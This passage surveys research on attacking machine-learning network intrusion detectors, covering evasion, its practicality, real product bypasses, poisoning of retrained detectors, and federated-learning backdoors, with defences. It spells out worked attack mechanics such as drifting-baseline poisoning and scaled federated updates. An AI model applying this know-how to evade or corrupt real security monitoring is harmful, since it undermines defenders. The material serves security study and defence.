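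Debicha and colleagues gave their attacker less knowledge. They split two public IoT datasets, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, in half. The defender trained a detector on one half of each, and the attacker trained a surrogate on the other. Both sides used four common machine-learning methods, including decision trees and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Before the attack, precision and recall were above 90% for all four methods. The attacker then altered flows until they evaded the surrogate, and sent the altered flows to the defender's model.

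Averaged over the four surrogates, the defender's detection rate fell to between 49% and 64%, depending on the method. XGBoost was the most robust, but results varied widely between attacks. Its detection of DDoS traffic fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. On ToN-IoT, detection of backdoor traffic, which gives an intruder hidden access to a machine, fell from over 90% to under 10% with every method.

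Many of the altered flows evaded the surrogate after only one step. The attacker most often changed only the duration, and on ToN-IoT the average change ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack. A real attacker could easily add a delay of that size. Other changes the method allows, such as withholding a packet or sending fewer bytes, might break the attack. Debicha and colleagues describe how an attacker could make all these changes to real packets, but their results come from altered flow records. The surrogate's training data also came from the same recordings as the defender's, an advantage few outsiders would have.

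## How well do these evasion attacks work outside the laboratory?

Most of the experiments described above gave the attacker something that a real intruder would first have to obtain, such as the model's weights, a list of its features or data from the same recordings. Researchers disagree about how many intruders could obtain these. elShehaby and Matrawy, of Carleton University, argue in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (revised March 2026) that few could. They accept that evasion can harm learned detectors, but argue that most published attacks rest on assumptions that favour the attacker, and that operators may pay for defences they don't need.

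### What an outsider would need

elShehaby and Matrawy organise their argument as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it branching out below. Some conditions are alternatives, while others must all hold at once. The tree first splits according to whether the attacker changes the feature values inside the detector or the packets on the network.

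An outsider can't access the feature values, because the detector calculates them after the traffic arrives. elShehaby and Matrawy therefore consider feature-space attacks, which alter these values directly, highly impractical, although most research on evading network detectors uses them. An intruder who had taken over the detector could access the values, but could also find a working change by trial and error, without gradients.

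Attackers do control their own packets, but besides keeping the attack working, they have to know which features to move and in which direction. That requires knowledge of the detector. elShehaby and Matrawy doubt that outsiders can get this knowledge from any of the usual sources:

- **The model.** An organisation that builds its own detector has no reason to publish it, and a purchased detector runs with different settings at each customer.
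- **Its outputs.** Alerts go to the security team and not to the sender of the traffic.
- **Its features.** An attacker can guess them from popular datasets, but the guess may be wrong. Some studies give the attacker the target's feature list and still call the attack black-box, a label that elShehaby and Matrawy reject.
- **Similar training data.** A surrogate needs labelled traffic that resembles the target's. They object that a 2023 botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues gave the attacker half of the target's training data, which nobody could collect just by listening to a network.

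In his talk *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, Matrawy (2025) gave examples from his group's tests of calculated changes that make little sense on a real network. One altered address ended in 0 instead of 5, so it referred to a whole network instead of a machine. Another change moved web traffic from port 443 to port 442, which a firewall would probably block. These examples cast doubt on attacks that assume any feature can be changed, but not on the methods in the previous section that leave addresses, protocols and ports alone.

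### Attacks that need less access

In the same attack tree, elShehaby and Matrawy consider three routes partly feasible: making blind changes, inferring the detector's behaviour from indirect signs, and training a surrogate on similar data.

Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi published a blind attack in 2024, in which an infected machine inside an organisation adds 1 to 100 random bytes to some of its packets without knowledge of the detector. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024), elShehaby and Matrawy reran the attack on four models of their own, using the original code and traffic recordings. The padding could reduce detection, but inconsistently. They also warn that blind changes can make the traffic easier to detect.

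An unreliable attack may still be useful to someone who can repeat it. Suppose that a random change gets past the detector 10% of the time and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true chance is probably lower, because similar changes tend to fail together against the same model. On average, 18 of the 20 attempts also raise alerts, so the attacker has to hope that analysts overlook them, which they might in a network with 1,000 false alerts a day.

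The objection about outputs is weaker when the detector blocks traffic. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, a research tool that needs only one kind of feedback, which is whether the target drops its packets. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, to make malicious traffic resemble normal traffic. However, a long series of dropped connections may attract attention.

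Indirect signs are harder to use. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) proposes a way to identify the features a detector is most sensitive to without direct access to it. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the method relies on response times, processor use and rates of dropped packets. An outsider can time responses but ordinarily cannot see the processor use of another organisation's sensor. These measurements also vary with network load, and collecting them takes long enough for someone to notice.

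Attacks that use a surrogate model have the most experimental support. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight attack methods to alter malicious flow records until they misled one neural network, then tested the records on a range of other models. With no defence in place, an average of 41% of the records passed as normal. That is a high rate for attacks aimed at a different model, but the surrogate and the targets used the same dataset, and the experiment altered records instead of packets, so an outsider should expect a lower rate. *Deep PackGen* (2023) comes closer to real conditions. Its program alters only the packets that the attacker sends, and was tested on classifiers not used in its training.

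An attacker may be able to buy a copy of a commercial product and test attacks against it, as Barreno and colleagues warned. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that settings differ between customers. That argument is stronger for a detector like Kitsune, which learns each network's normal traffic, than for SnortML, whose models Cisco trains centrally.

### Does retraining defeat an attack?

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether an attack survives when the defender keeps updating the model. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with records sorted by day, and trained three detectors on it: a simple neural network, a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring inputs, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features much like the three-feature detector in the previous section. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample of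 all the data so far, so that it wouldn't forget older attacks.

elShehaby and Matrawy gave their attacker full knowledge of the model on the first day, called day n, and the ability to edit the features directly. They chose such a powerful attacker because they reasoned that if simple retraining could make the attack less effective even then, it should also help against weaker attackers. They computed the changes with FGSM and two iterative methods, and tested them on the day n model and on the models from the next two days.

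The table shows the results for projected gradient descent, one of the iterative methods. Each cell gives the share of attacks detected, then the share of normal flows wrongly flagged. The second figure can be derived from the published scores because they imply that the test had equal numbers of attacks and normal flows.

| Detector | Before the attack | Day n | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
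|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% / 0.5% | 50% / under 0.1% | 90% / 0.4% | 86% / 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | 100% / 0.6% | 92% / 75% | 97% / 11% | 98% / 4% |
| SVM | 100% / 0.4% | 0% / 70% | 100% / 0.4% | 100% / 0.4% |

All three detectors were back above 90% accuracy after one retraining, although the new training data contained no altered examples. But the simple neural network, which had missed almost nothing before the attack, still missed about 10% of the altered attacks, and 14% a day later. That rate may be high enough for an intruder who can try several times to get through.

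The convolutional network lost accuracy mainly by raising false alarms. It raised them because elShehaby and Matrawy altered every flow in the test set, including the normal ones. An outside intruder can't usually alter other people's traffic, so these false alarms have little to do with evasion.

The SVM's complete recovery is surprising, because retraining on data that includes all the earlier days would normally preserve the signs of many weights, which is often enough for an attack to transfer. This may have happened because the makers of the dataset staged various scenarios over the days of recording, so a new day might change the model more than a day of ordinary office traffic would.

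The simulated attacker also did not try to adapt. An attacker with outdated weights could compensate by changing the features more, as with an imperfect surrogate. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an updated model can remain vulnerable to an old attack, or even let through inputs that the previous model caught. They expect retraining to make little difference to blind changes, which don't depend on the weights. Daily retraining also requires fresh labels and gives outsiders a new chance to corrupt the training data.

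### Weaknesses in the test data

Both sides of this debate draw their numbers from a small group of public datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Applied to Intrusion and Malware Scenarios*, Martins, Cruz and colleagues (2020) found that intrusion researchers used very few datasets and that the most popular one was badly out of date. More recent work has some of the same problems. Espindola, Santin and Casimiro (2026) surveyed 94 studies from 2022 to 2025 in *Computer Science Review* and found a persistent bias towards feature-space attacks, results tied to particular datasets and overly optimistic assumptions about what attackers know. This largely agrees with elShehaby and Matrawy's criticism. Espindola and colleagues also see progress, including more realistic data from IoT and industrial networks.

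Some of the labels in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are wrong. elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2022 analysis by Liu and colleagues that found errors in both datasets, and they agree with its findings on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which they used. Han and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both relied partly on CIC-IDS2017. Wrong labels can distort evasion rates as well as accuracy figures. If a harmless flow is labelled "attack" and a small change makes the model pass it, the result counts as a successful evasion even though there was no attack to hide.

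Cleaning the data introduces other choices. elShehaby and Matrawy found thousands of numbers stored as text and a few extreme values that distorted the averages. For one feature, the longest packet that the victim sent back, four records out of millions had values near 6,000, and removing the extremes cut the range to 1,500. Removing such values makes training more stable, but a working detector has to classify every flow it receives, including those with extreme values.

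Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. A flood attack can produce thousands of almost identical flows. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of 1,000 such flows to training and 20% to testing, the model has already seen near copies of all 200 test flows. It can score almost perfectly without having learned to recognise a flood that looks slightly different. elShehaby and Matrawy's detectors were trained and tested on an 80–20 split of records from the same dataset, so leakage may account for part of their initial accuracy of about 99.7%. Testing on whole attacks or later days held out from training would be more demanding.

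A detector can also learn peculiarities of the network its training data came from. If every attack in a test network came from a machine with an unusual packet size, the model may learn to recognize the packet size instead of the attack, and then fail on a network where intruders use ordinary machines. An evasion experiment on this model would mostly measure how easily an attacker can change the packet size. Alatawi partly addresses the problem by using a collection that combines several datasets, but a model trained on several networks can still fail on a new one.

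The choice of test examples matters too. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reports finding and correcting a flaw in its evasion test, which in an earlier version contained only attacks. A detector that flags everything gets a perfect score on such a test, although it would be unusable in practice.

These flaws don't consistently favour attackers or defenders. Detectors may perform worse in working networks than in tests, in which case some intruders could get through without disguising their traffic. Evasion attacks tuned to a dataset's peculiarities may also fail in working networks.

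### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from inputs optimised to mislead a model. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, and no sign of gradient calculations.

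This sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it can miss successful attacks. A minimal gradient attack would often produce an uncertain page, since it stops just past the decision boundary. An attacker who pushed further could have produced pages that the detector confidently accepted, and no expert would have reviewed those. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

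They also argue that attackers face systems in which a model is only one of several defences. Facebook's spam detection, for example, had four layers. The first layers aimed to stop attacks at scale, including repeated probing, and only a few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. The system's response combined several layers and was delayed, so a spammer had trouble working out what had caused it.

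Apruzzese and colleagues also consider the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency in queries, but the extra working time may matter more to a criminal. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

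*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds no new field evidence.

Attackers may be able to evade learned models without calculating a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could generate random changes to a file, keep the one that works best and repeat. Intruders can also change how they behave. According to Trend Micro's *Catch Evasive Threats That Hide Behind Real Network Traffic*, targeted attackers already hide their activity in an organisation's own traffic. For instance, an intruder who moves stolen files through a cloud service that staff use every day may produce flows that look normal, even if the intruder doesn't know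 whether a model monitors the traffic.

### Bypasses of deployed products

The clearest public cases come from products that inspect files, email and web pages. In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber described how to bypass Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to classify program files. Its researchers found that the model relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a file, and was strongly biased towards one particular game. Adding selected strings to a malicious file made the model classify it as safe, even though the malicious program was unchanged.

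Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database says this worked for all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives a figure of about 85% and adds that Cylance's own tests produced a bypass 50% of the time. Either way, the warning says, an unsophisticated attacker could exploit the flaw.

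Cylance issued a patch within three days. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features couldn't dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop attacks that used the published strings but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features. It advised the makers of such products to keep signatures and rules alongside the learned model.

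Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Researchers collected these scores and used them to train a surrogate, a copy of the scoring model. According to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned from the copy to get emails past the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered and rates the flaw as low severity. It says that the copied score was an intermediate one that didn't decide by itself whether to block a message, and that most customers also used a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint has an interest in playing the problem down, but its advice confirms how the scores could leak. If a customer's mail server returned a message sent to a nonexistent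 address, the returned copy could include the score, so an outsider could see model output that the system wasn't designed to reveal.

Miao and colleagues (2023) tested Google's phishing-page detector, which produced more than 3.5 million browser warnings a week in July 2022. A page had to get past two classifiers, and a technique that had worked on an older version still worked against one of them.

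All three cases are the work of researchers, and none involves a network intrusion detector. They show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a deployed machine-learning product by studying it, but the same approach may not work on network traffic, which is harder to alter. There appears to be no well-documented case of an intruder using these methods to evade a commercial network detector that relies on machine learning. That is weak evidence of safety, because an operator may never learn of an evasion that raises no alert. Apruzzese and colleagues' database search also predates February 2023, so it can't rule out more recent incidents.

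### Can AI agents make probing cheaper?

If an attack mainly requires skilled labour, software that does some of this work could make attacks easier. ExtraHop's *AI is Exposing EDR Defenses. Here's How to Close the Gap* (July 2026) described research by the security company SpecterOps on a leading endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, which monitors individual computers. An AI agent with a copy of the software and a reverse-engineering tool worked out the product's internal detection logic in hours. ExtraHop sells network detection, so it has an interest in making endpoint products look vulnerable.

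The experiment supports the concern about products that attackers can buy or download, since the agent had access to the software. An attacker wouldn't have this access to a detector that runs only inside the victim's network. Recovering the detection logic is also only a step towards evasion.

The evidence for network traffic comes from laboratories. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes AdvTG, a 2025 system that uses a language model and reinforcement learning to generate traffic that deceives deep-learning detectors. AdvTG doesn't establish that an agent can evade a deployed network detector more cheaply than a skilled person can.

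## How can an attacker corrupt what a detector learns?

Poisoning can teach a detector to treat an attack as normal, so that the attacker no longer has to disguise it, whereas an intruder who relies on evasion has to disguise every attack.

Detectors that keep learning from live traffic are the most exposed, because nobody can check all of it by hand. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare the attacker's position to having "append" permission without "write" permission, because outsiders can add training examples by sending traffic but can't edit the stored ones. Attackers can also add examples of their choice to collections of known attacks. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* gives the example of honeypots, decoy machines that attract intruders so that defenders can collect their malicious software for training.

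An attacker can also exploit the way training data is labelled. Few organisations can pay analysts to label millions of flows, so they often use another tool's output as labels. If that tool is a signature-based IDS, every attack its signatures miss enters the training data as normal traffic. An attacker who finds such a gap can send the attack repeatedly until the learned model has the same gap. Shared threat feeds, in which organisations exchange lists of hostile addresses and files, pass one contributor's mistakes on to every subscriber. An anomaly detector that learns from traffic it has just accepted in effect supplies its own labels, so an attacker can gradually change what it accepts.

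### A baseline that follows the attacker

Take a detector that monitors a single number, such as connections per minute, and keeps a running baseline μ. The baseline starts at 100. The detector accepts any reading x within 50 of the baseline and raises an alarm for the rest. After each accepted reading it updates the baseline:

μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1x

An attacker wants a reading of 300 to pass. Sending it immediately would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends 150, the highest reading the detector accepts. This moves the baseline from 100 to 105, so the attacker can send 155 next. If the attacker supplies every reading and sets each one 50 above the current baseline, the baseline rises by 5 each time without raising an alarm. After 30 steps it reaches 250, and the reading of 300 passes.

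In most networks, honest users supply some of the readings. Suppose that they always produce a reading of 100 and that the attacker supplies a share p of the updates. An attacker's reading raises the baseline by 5, and an honest one pulls it back by a tenth of its distance from 100. The average change per update is

5p − 0.1(1 − p)(μ − 100)

This is zero when μ = 100 + 50p / (1 − p), so the average drift stalls there.

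| Attacker's share of updates | Where the baseline stalls | Highest reading accepted there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102.6 | 152.6 |
| 20% | 112.5 | 162.5 |
| 40% | 133.3 | 183.3 |
| 60% | It doesn't stall | No limit |

If honest readings make up more than half of the updates, the baseline stops drifting, on average, before it reaches 150. If they make up less than half, it eventually passes 150. Honest readings of 100 are then more than 50 away from the baseline, so the detector rejects them and raises an alarm for each one. Only the attacker's readings still update the baseline, and each one increases it by 5.

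The stalling point is an average, so it offers less protection than the table suggests. Eleven attacker readings in a row raise the baseline from 100 to 155 and lock out honest traffic. Such a run is very unlikely if readings arrive in random order and the attacker supplies a fifth of them, but the attacker can choose when to send. A fifth of a day's readings, sent in a quiet hour of the night, could easily make up more than half of that hour's updates.

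### Limits on how far a model can move

Kloft and Laskov analysed the same process for a detector with many features. The detector represents normal traffic by a centre, the average of the training examples, and accepts anything within a fixed radius of it. The best attack is again to place each new example at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the intrusion the attacker wants the detector to accept.

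The attacker's progress depends on how the detector forgets. If the centre is an average over a window of n examples, and each new example replaces an average one, then i attack examples move the centre by i/n radii. The baseline above is a one-dimensional case with n = 10 and a radius of 50, so 30 examples move it by three radii, or 150. A detector that never forgets is far harder to move, because each new example counts for less than the one before. Its displacement is at most

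ln(1 + i/n)

An attacker would need at least 191 examples instead of 30 to move that detector by three radii, and more than 4,000 instead of 60 to move it by six. But a detector that weights old and new traffic equally also adapts poorly to legitimate changes, which continuous learning is meant to handle.

When the attacker supplies only a share ν of the examples, the expected displacement can't exceed ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. This is the stalling formula from the baseline example, measured in radii. An intrusion outside the accepted region by more than this limit should stay detectable.

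To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov sampled 2,950 requests from ten days of web traffic they recorded at a German research institute. They also collected 69 malicious requests based on 20 real exploits, and represented every request by the three-byte sequences it contained. An attacker with full control over new training data could get each exploit accepted by replacing between 2% and 35% of a 250-request training set. For each new example, the detector discarded the most similar stored one. In simulations with many features, this rule was even less secure than replacing an average example, although it might be expected to preserve variety and slow the attack.

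An attacker with partial control was predicted to need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulated attacks closely matched these predictions. The attack succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14% for the exploit furthest from normal traffic, and succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5% for the closest.

Kloft and Laskov argue that generating so much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a highly visible site, but it may be feasible on a smaller one. If a site receives a million honest requests a day, an attacker would need about 179,000 malicious ones to make up 15.2% of the total. That is about two per second, which a modest botnet could send. However, the attacker builds these requests by joining pieces of normal ones, so they would have to be unusually long, and an operator might notice.

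The theory also assumes that honest traffic keeps the same average throughout the attack. In practice, operators retrain detectors because that average changes, and an attacker could push in the direction traffic is already growing. On the other hand, the theory assumes an attacker who knows the trained model exactly and can place examples wherever the attack requires, which real attackers often can't do. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* examines three other common anomaly detection methods and estimates the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker would need for each.

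Kloft and Laskov's defence monitors false alarms and stops the detector from learning when they become too frequent. As an attacker shifts the model, honest traffic starts to fall outside the accepted region, and the resulting rise in false alarms can reveal the attack before it succeeds. Their detector normally flagged 0.1% of honest requests, and they found 0.5% to be a reasonable cutoff. With this cutoff, the bound for an attacker with a 15% share rises slightly, from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

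An operator doesn't know straight away which alarms are false, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new training data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If attackers can produce harmless traffic that looks suspicious, they may also be able to use the cutoff to stop the detector from learning, so that it becomes outdated.

### Poisoning a detector for a whole backbone

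Internet providers face a different detection problem, because a denial-of-service flood may be obvious at the victim's end but disappear among the other traffic on a large backbone link. In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that analyzes all the links together using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most.

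Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few such directions describe most of the normal variation. On Abilene, a research backbone in the United States, four were enough. The detector splits each new set of link measurements x into a part that these directions explain and a residual that they don't. It raises an alarm when

‖(I − P)(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the average of the training data, and P extracts the part that the normal directions explain. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the measurements unchanged, and Q is the alarm threshold. A flood along one path through the network usually breaks the normal pattern and leaves a large residual.

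PCA selects the directions in which traffic varies most, so an attacker can influence the selection by sending traffic that adds variance. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) simulated an attacker who controls one of the sites where traffic enters the backbone. During the training week, the attacker sends irregular bursts of meaningless traffic (chaff) along the path they plan to flood later. PCA then treats strong variation along that path as normal, and the later flood leaves a smaller residual.

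Chaff helps hide a flood by rotating the directions the detector learns as normal toward the flood's direction. If a flood changes the measurements by an amount δ, and its direction makes an angle θ with the normal directions, it adds a residual of about δ · sin θ. At an angle of 80 degrees, the residual is 0.98δ, which is nearly the whole change. If chaff reduces the angle to 20 degrees, the residual falls to 0.34δ, so the attacker can send almost three times as much traffic for the same residual.

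Rubinstein and colleagues used traffic measurements recorded every five minutes at Abilene's 12 sites. The detector missed 4% of simulated floods when trained on clean data. Chaff that increased average traffic on the path by about 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The most effective realistic attacker monitored the local link and sent more chaff when the link was already busy, which increases the variance more than random bursts do.

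At a miss rate of 24%, the detector still catches most floods, but an attacker who spreads the poisoning over several weeks can evade it more often. Because the detector retrains every week, the attacker can start with very little chaff and add more each week. Each retraining on poisoned data makes the detector more likely to treat the next, slightly larger amount as normal. When the attacker increased the chaff by 5% from week to week, the attack had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The researchers call this the "Boiling Frog" strategy. It works like the drifting baseline, except that the shift happens from week to week instead of from one reading to the next.

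Keeping more than four directions in PCA didn't help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) therefore replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values affect less. It is the median of the distances between the readings and their median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, it is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,000, it is still 1, while the standard deviation jumps from 1.4 to about 395. The paper's method, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with a large spread by this measure and sets its alarm threshold with a formula that allows for more frequent extreme values.

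*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes these tests more fully. They covered all 144 combinations of entry and exit site in the network. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed close to random guessing. ANTIDOTE lost much less of its accuracy and protected nearly all the paths better. Without poisoning, it performed almost as well as the original. Its advantage depends on the attacker remaining in the minority, because the median also shifts once poisoned readings outnumber genuine ones.

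The researchers got these results by adding simulated chaff and floods to recorded traffic. They didn't test whether an operator would notice the chaff on a live network, or whether routers and users would react to it. An increase of a few percent on one path would be hard to notice, though, because ordinary traffic varies more than that over a day.

### Teaching a system to block legitimate traffic

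An attacker can also poison a system so that it blocks the traffic it is supposed to protect. Research on this began with software that writes its own signatures. Such a program collects traffic from suspicious sources, looks for content that many samples share, and writes a rule to block it. It can react to a new computer worm much faster than a person can, but it lets suspicious sources choose the content that it blocks.

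Chung and Mok described the resulting weakness in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). The attacker first behaves suspiciously, for instance by scanning the network, so that the software starts collecting samples. The attacker then sends content that also occurs in ordinary requests. The software writes a signature for this content and blocks every legitimate user whose requests contain it. In a 2007 paper, Chung and Mok argued that checking new signatures against a store of normal traffic isn't a sufficient defense, partly because future legitimate traffic may contain material that isn't in the store yet.

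In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song studied programs that learn worm signatures from a pool of malicious samples and a pool of harmless ones. An attacker who writes the malicious samples can fill them with misleading features, which prevents the program from learning an accurate signature or severely delays it. The attack works even if every sample is labelled correctly.

Nelson measured a similar effect on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes learns a spam score for each word from messages that the user has sorted, and combines these scores to classify a new message. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. When the user correctly marks them as spam, the words' scores rise, and legitimate messages that contain those words start to look like spam.

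The table shows the share of legitimate messages that the filter still classified as legitimate when attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 1,000 messages. The filter sent the rest to the spam folder or to a folder for uncertain cases.

| Words in the attack emails | Without a defence | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 95% |
| A spelling dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Words common in Usenet discussion groups | 47% | 95% |
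| Idealised optimal attack | 4.6% | 95% |

The victim may switch off a filter that diverts half of their legitimate mail, just as they may switch off an IDS that raises too many false alerts.

The defence in the last column is Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each suspect message, RONI trains the filter once with the message and once without it, then compares the two versions on a set of test messages. If adding the message reduces accuracy by an unusual amount, RONI removes the message from the training data. RONI rejected all of the dictionary emails.

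RONI did much worse against an attack on one future email, such as a competitor's offer. The attacker guesses words that the email will contain and sends spam with only those words. Few of the test messages resemble the target, so testing on them reveals little of the damage. RONI removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

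Nelson also found that RONI is slow, because it trains several classifiers for every message, and that it may reject the first examples of a new type of spam. Both problems would be worse in a network with a million flows a day. An operator could test the day's data in batches, grouped by source, but a small amount of poisoned data in a large batch might go undetected.

### Backdoors and jointly trained models

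A backdoor causes errors only on traffic that contains the attacker's chosen pattern, called the trigger, whereas a drifting baseline or a distorted set of principal components causes errors on everyone's traffic. The trigger could be a rare but valid combination of packet sizes, which the attacker can easily add to a later intrusion and which legitimate traffic almost never contains.

Another of Nelson's experiments with SpamBayes works like a backdoor, although he classifies it differently. The attacker sends harmless-looking emails whose headers resemble those of the planned spam, and the user marks them as legitimate. The filter learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail. It missed about 10% of the spam with these headers without the attack, and more than 80% once the attack emails made up about 1% of the training set. Other spam still went to the spam folder, so the user would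 have had little reason to suspect anything.

SpamBayes is an easy target for this attack because it scores each word or header separately. A model that considers all features together learns less about the trigger from a harmless flow that contains it, since the other features already identify the flow as normal. Against such a model, the attacker would do better to put the trigger in harmless flows that look somewhat like attacks, because the model needs the extra evidence to classify them as normal.

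Some defences look for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a trained model. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves that these traces can disappear in a simplified model of wide neural networks. A cluster of mislabelled examples normally changes how sharply the model's output responds to its input, and the change grows with the square of the attack's strength. But if the poisoned examples are almost identical to genuine ones, the attack can remain effective while this trace vanishes. The result concerns machine learning in general and covers one family of defences. An attacker on a network would still have to produce real traffic that meets the proof's conditions and get it mislabelled.

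Federated learning, in which several sites train one model together, gives attackers a more direct way to corrupt the model. In each round, every site trains the current model on local data and sends its changes to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest site can send arbitrary values instead.

Suppose ten sites jointly train the three-feature detector from the section on evasion, which raises an alarm for scores above 1.0 and gave an attack flow a score of 1.7. The model now has a fourth feature, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. An attacker who controls one site wants this feature's weight to be −1.5, so that the attack flow scores only 0.2 when it carries the trigger. The trigger never appears in the other nine sites' data, so their training leaves the weight at 0. Averaging would reduce a change of −1.5 from the attacker's site to −0.15, so the attacker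 returns −15 instead. The average is then −1.5, and the backdoor is in place after one round.

The server can limit the size of each site's changes. With a limit of 1, the dishonest site can lower the weight by only 0.1 per round, but after eight rounds the attack flow scores 0.9 and passes. Honest readings pulled the baseline back in the drifting-baseline example, but honest sites don't correct the weight here because their data contains no examples of the trigger.

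Taking the median of the ten changes instead of the average would defeat this attack, since nine of them are 0. It would also discard what an honest site has learned if it is the first to encounter a new kind of intrusion. Sites with different devices and users return different changes, so the server can't always distinguish an unusual site from a dishonest one. Some federated systems also encrypt the individual changes so that the server can read only their sum. This protects the sites' privacy but makes each change harder to check.

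The attacker may not need to control a site. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues studied home gateways that jointly learn the normal behaviour of connected devices. Their attacker controlled some of the devices but none of the gateways. The compromised devices mixed small amounts of malicious traffic into their normal traffic, and the honest gateways trained on it and passed the backdoor on to the shared model. A compromised camera in one household could therefore, in principle, affect the detector in all the others. The experiments used recordings from 46 devices.

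### How often should a detector retrain?

Retraining helps a detector keep up with concept drift and, as elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment showed, makes evasion less effective, but each round also gives an attacker a chance to poison the training data. With the update factor of 0.1, the drifting baseline needs 22 updates to cover 90% of a lasting change in honest traffic, and an attacker who supplies all the readings needs 30 updates to get the reading of 300 accepted. Lowering the factor to 0.01 slows both about tenfold, to 229 updates for the baseline and 300 for the attacker.

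Slower learning doesn't change where the average drift stalls, because that depends only on the attacker's share and the accepted distance. An attacker with a constant 20% share moves the baseline to 112.5 whether learning is fast or slow. But slower learning helps against short bursts. With a factor of 0.01, an attacker needs 101 readings in a row to lock out honest traffic instead of 11, so a quiet hour may no longer be long enough for the attack.

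Operators can improve on this trade-off by changing what the detector learns from as well as how often it learns. They could limit how much any one source contributes to the training data, which reduces the attacker's share in Kloft and Laskov's bound. But a limit per address does little against an attacker with a thousand infected machines. A limit per hour that keeps quiet periods from counting for more than busy ones would make night-time bursts less effective.

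An operator is more likely to catch a gradual attack by comparing each new model with an older, reviewed one than with last week's. If the baseline detector required a review whenever μ moved more than 30 from its last approved value, the attacker would trigger one at the seventh step. Legitimate growth would also trigger reviews, which take staff time. An operator can also test each new model on a fixed collection of known attacks before installing it. That would reveal a general loss of detection, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the collection.

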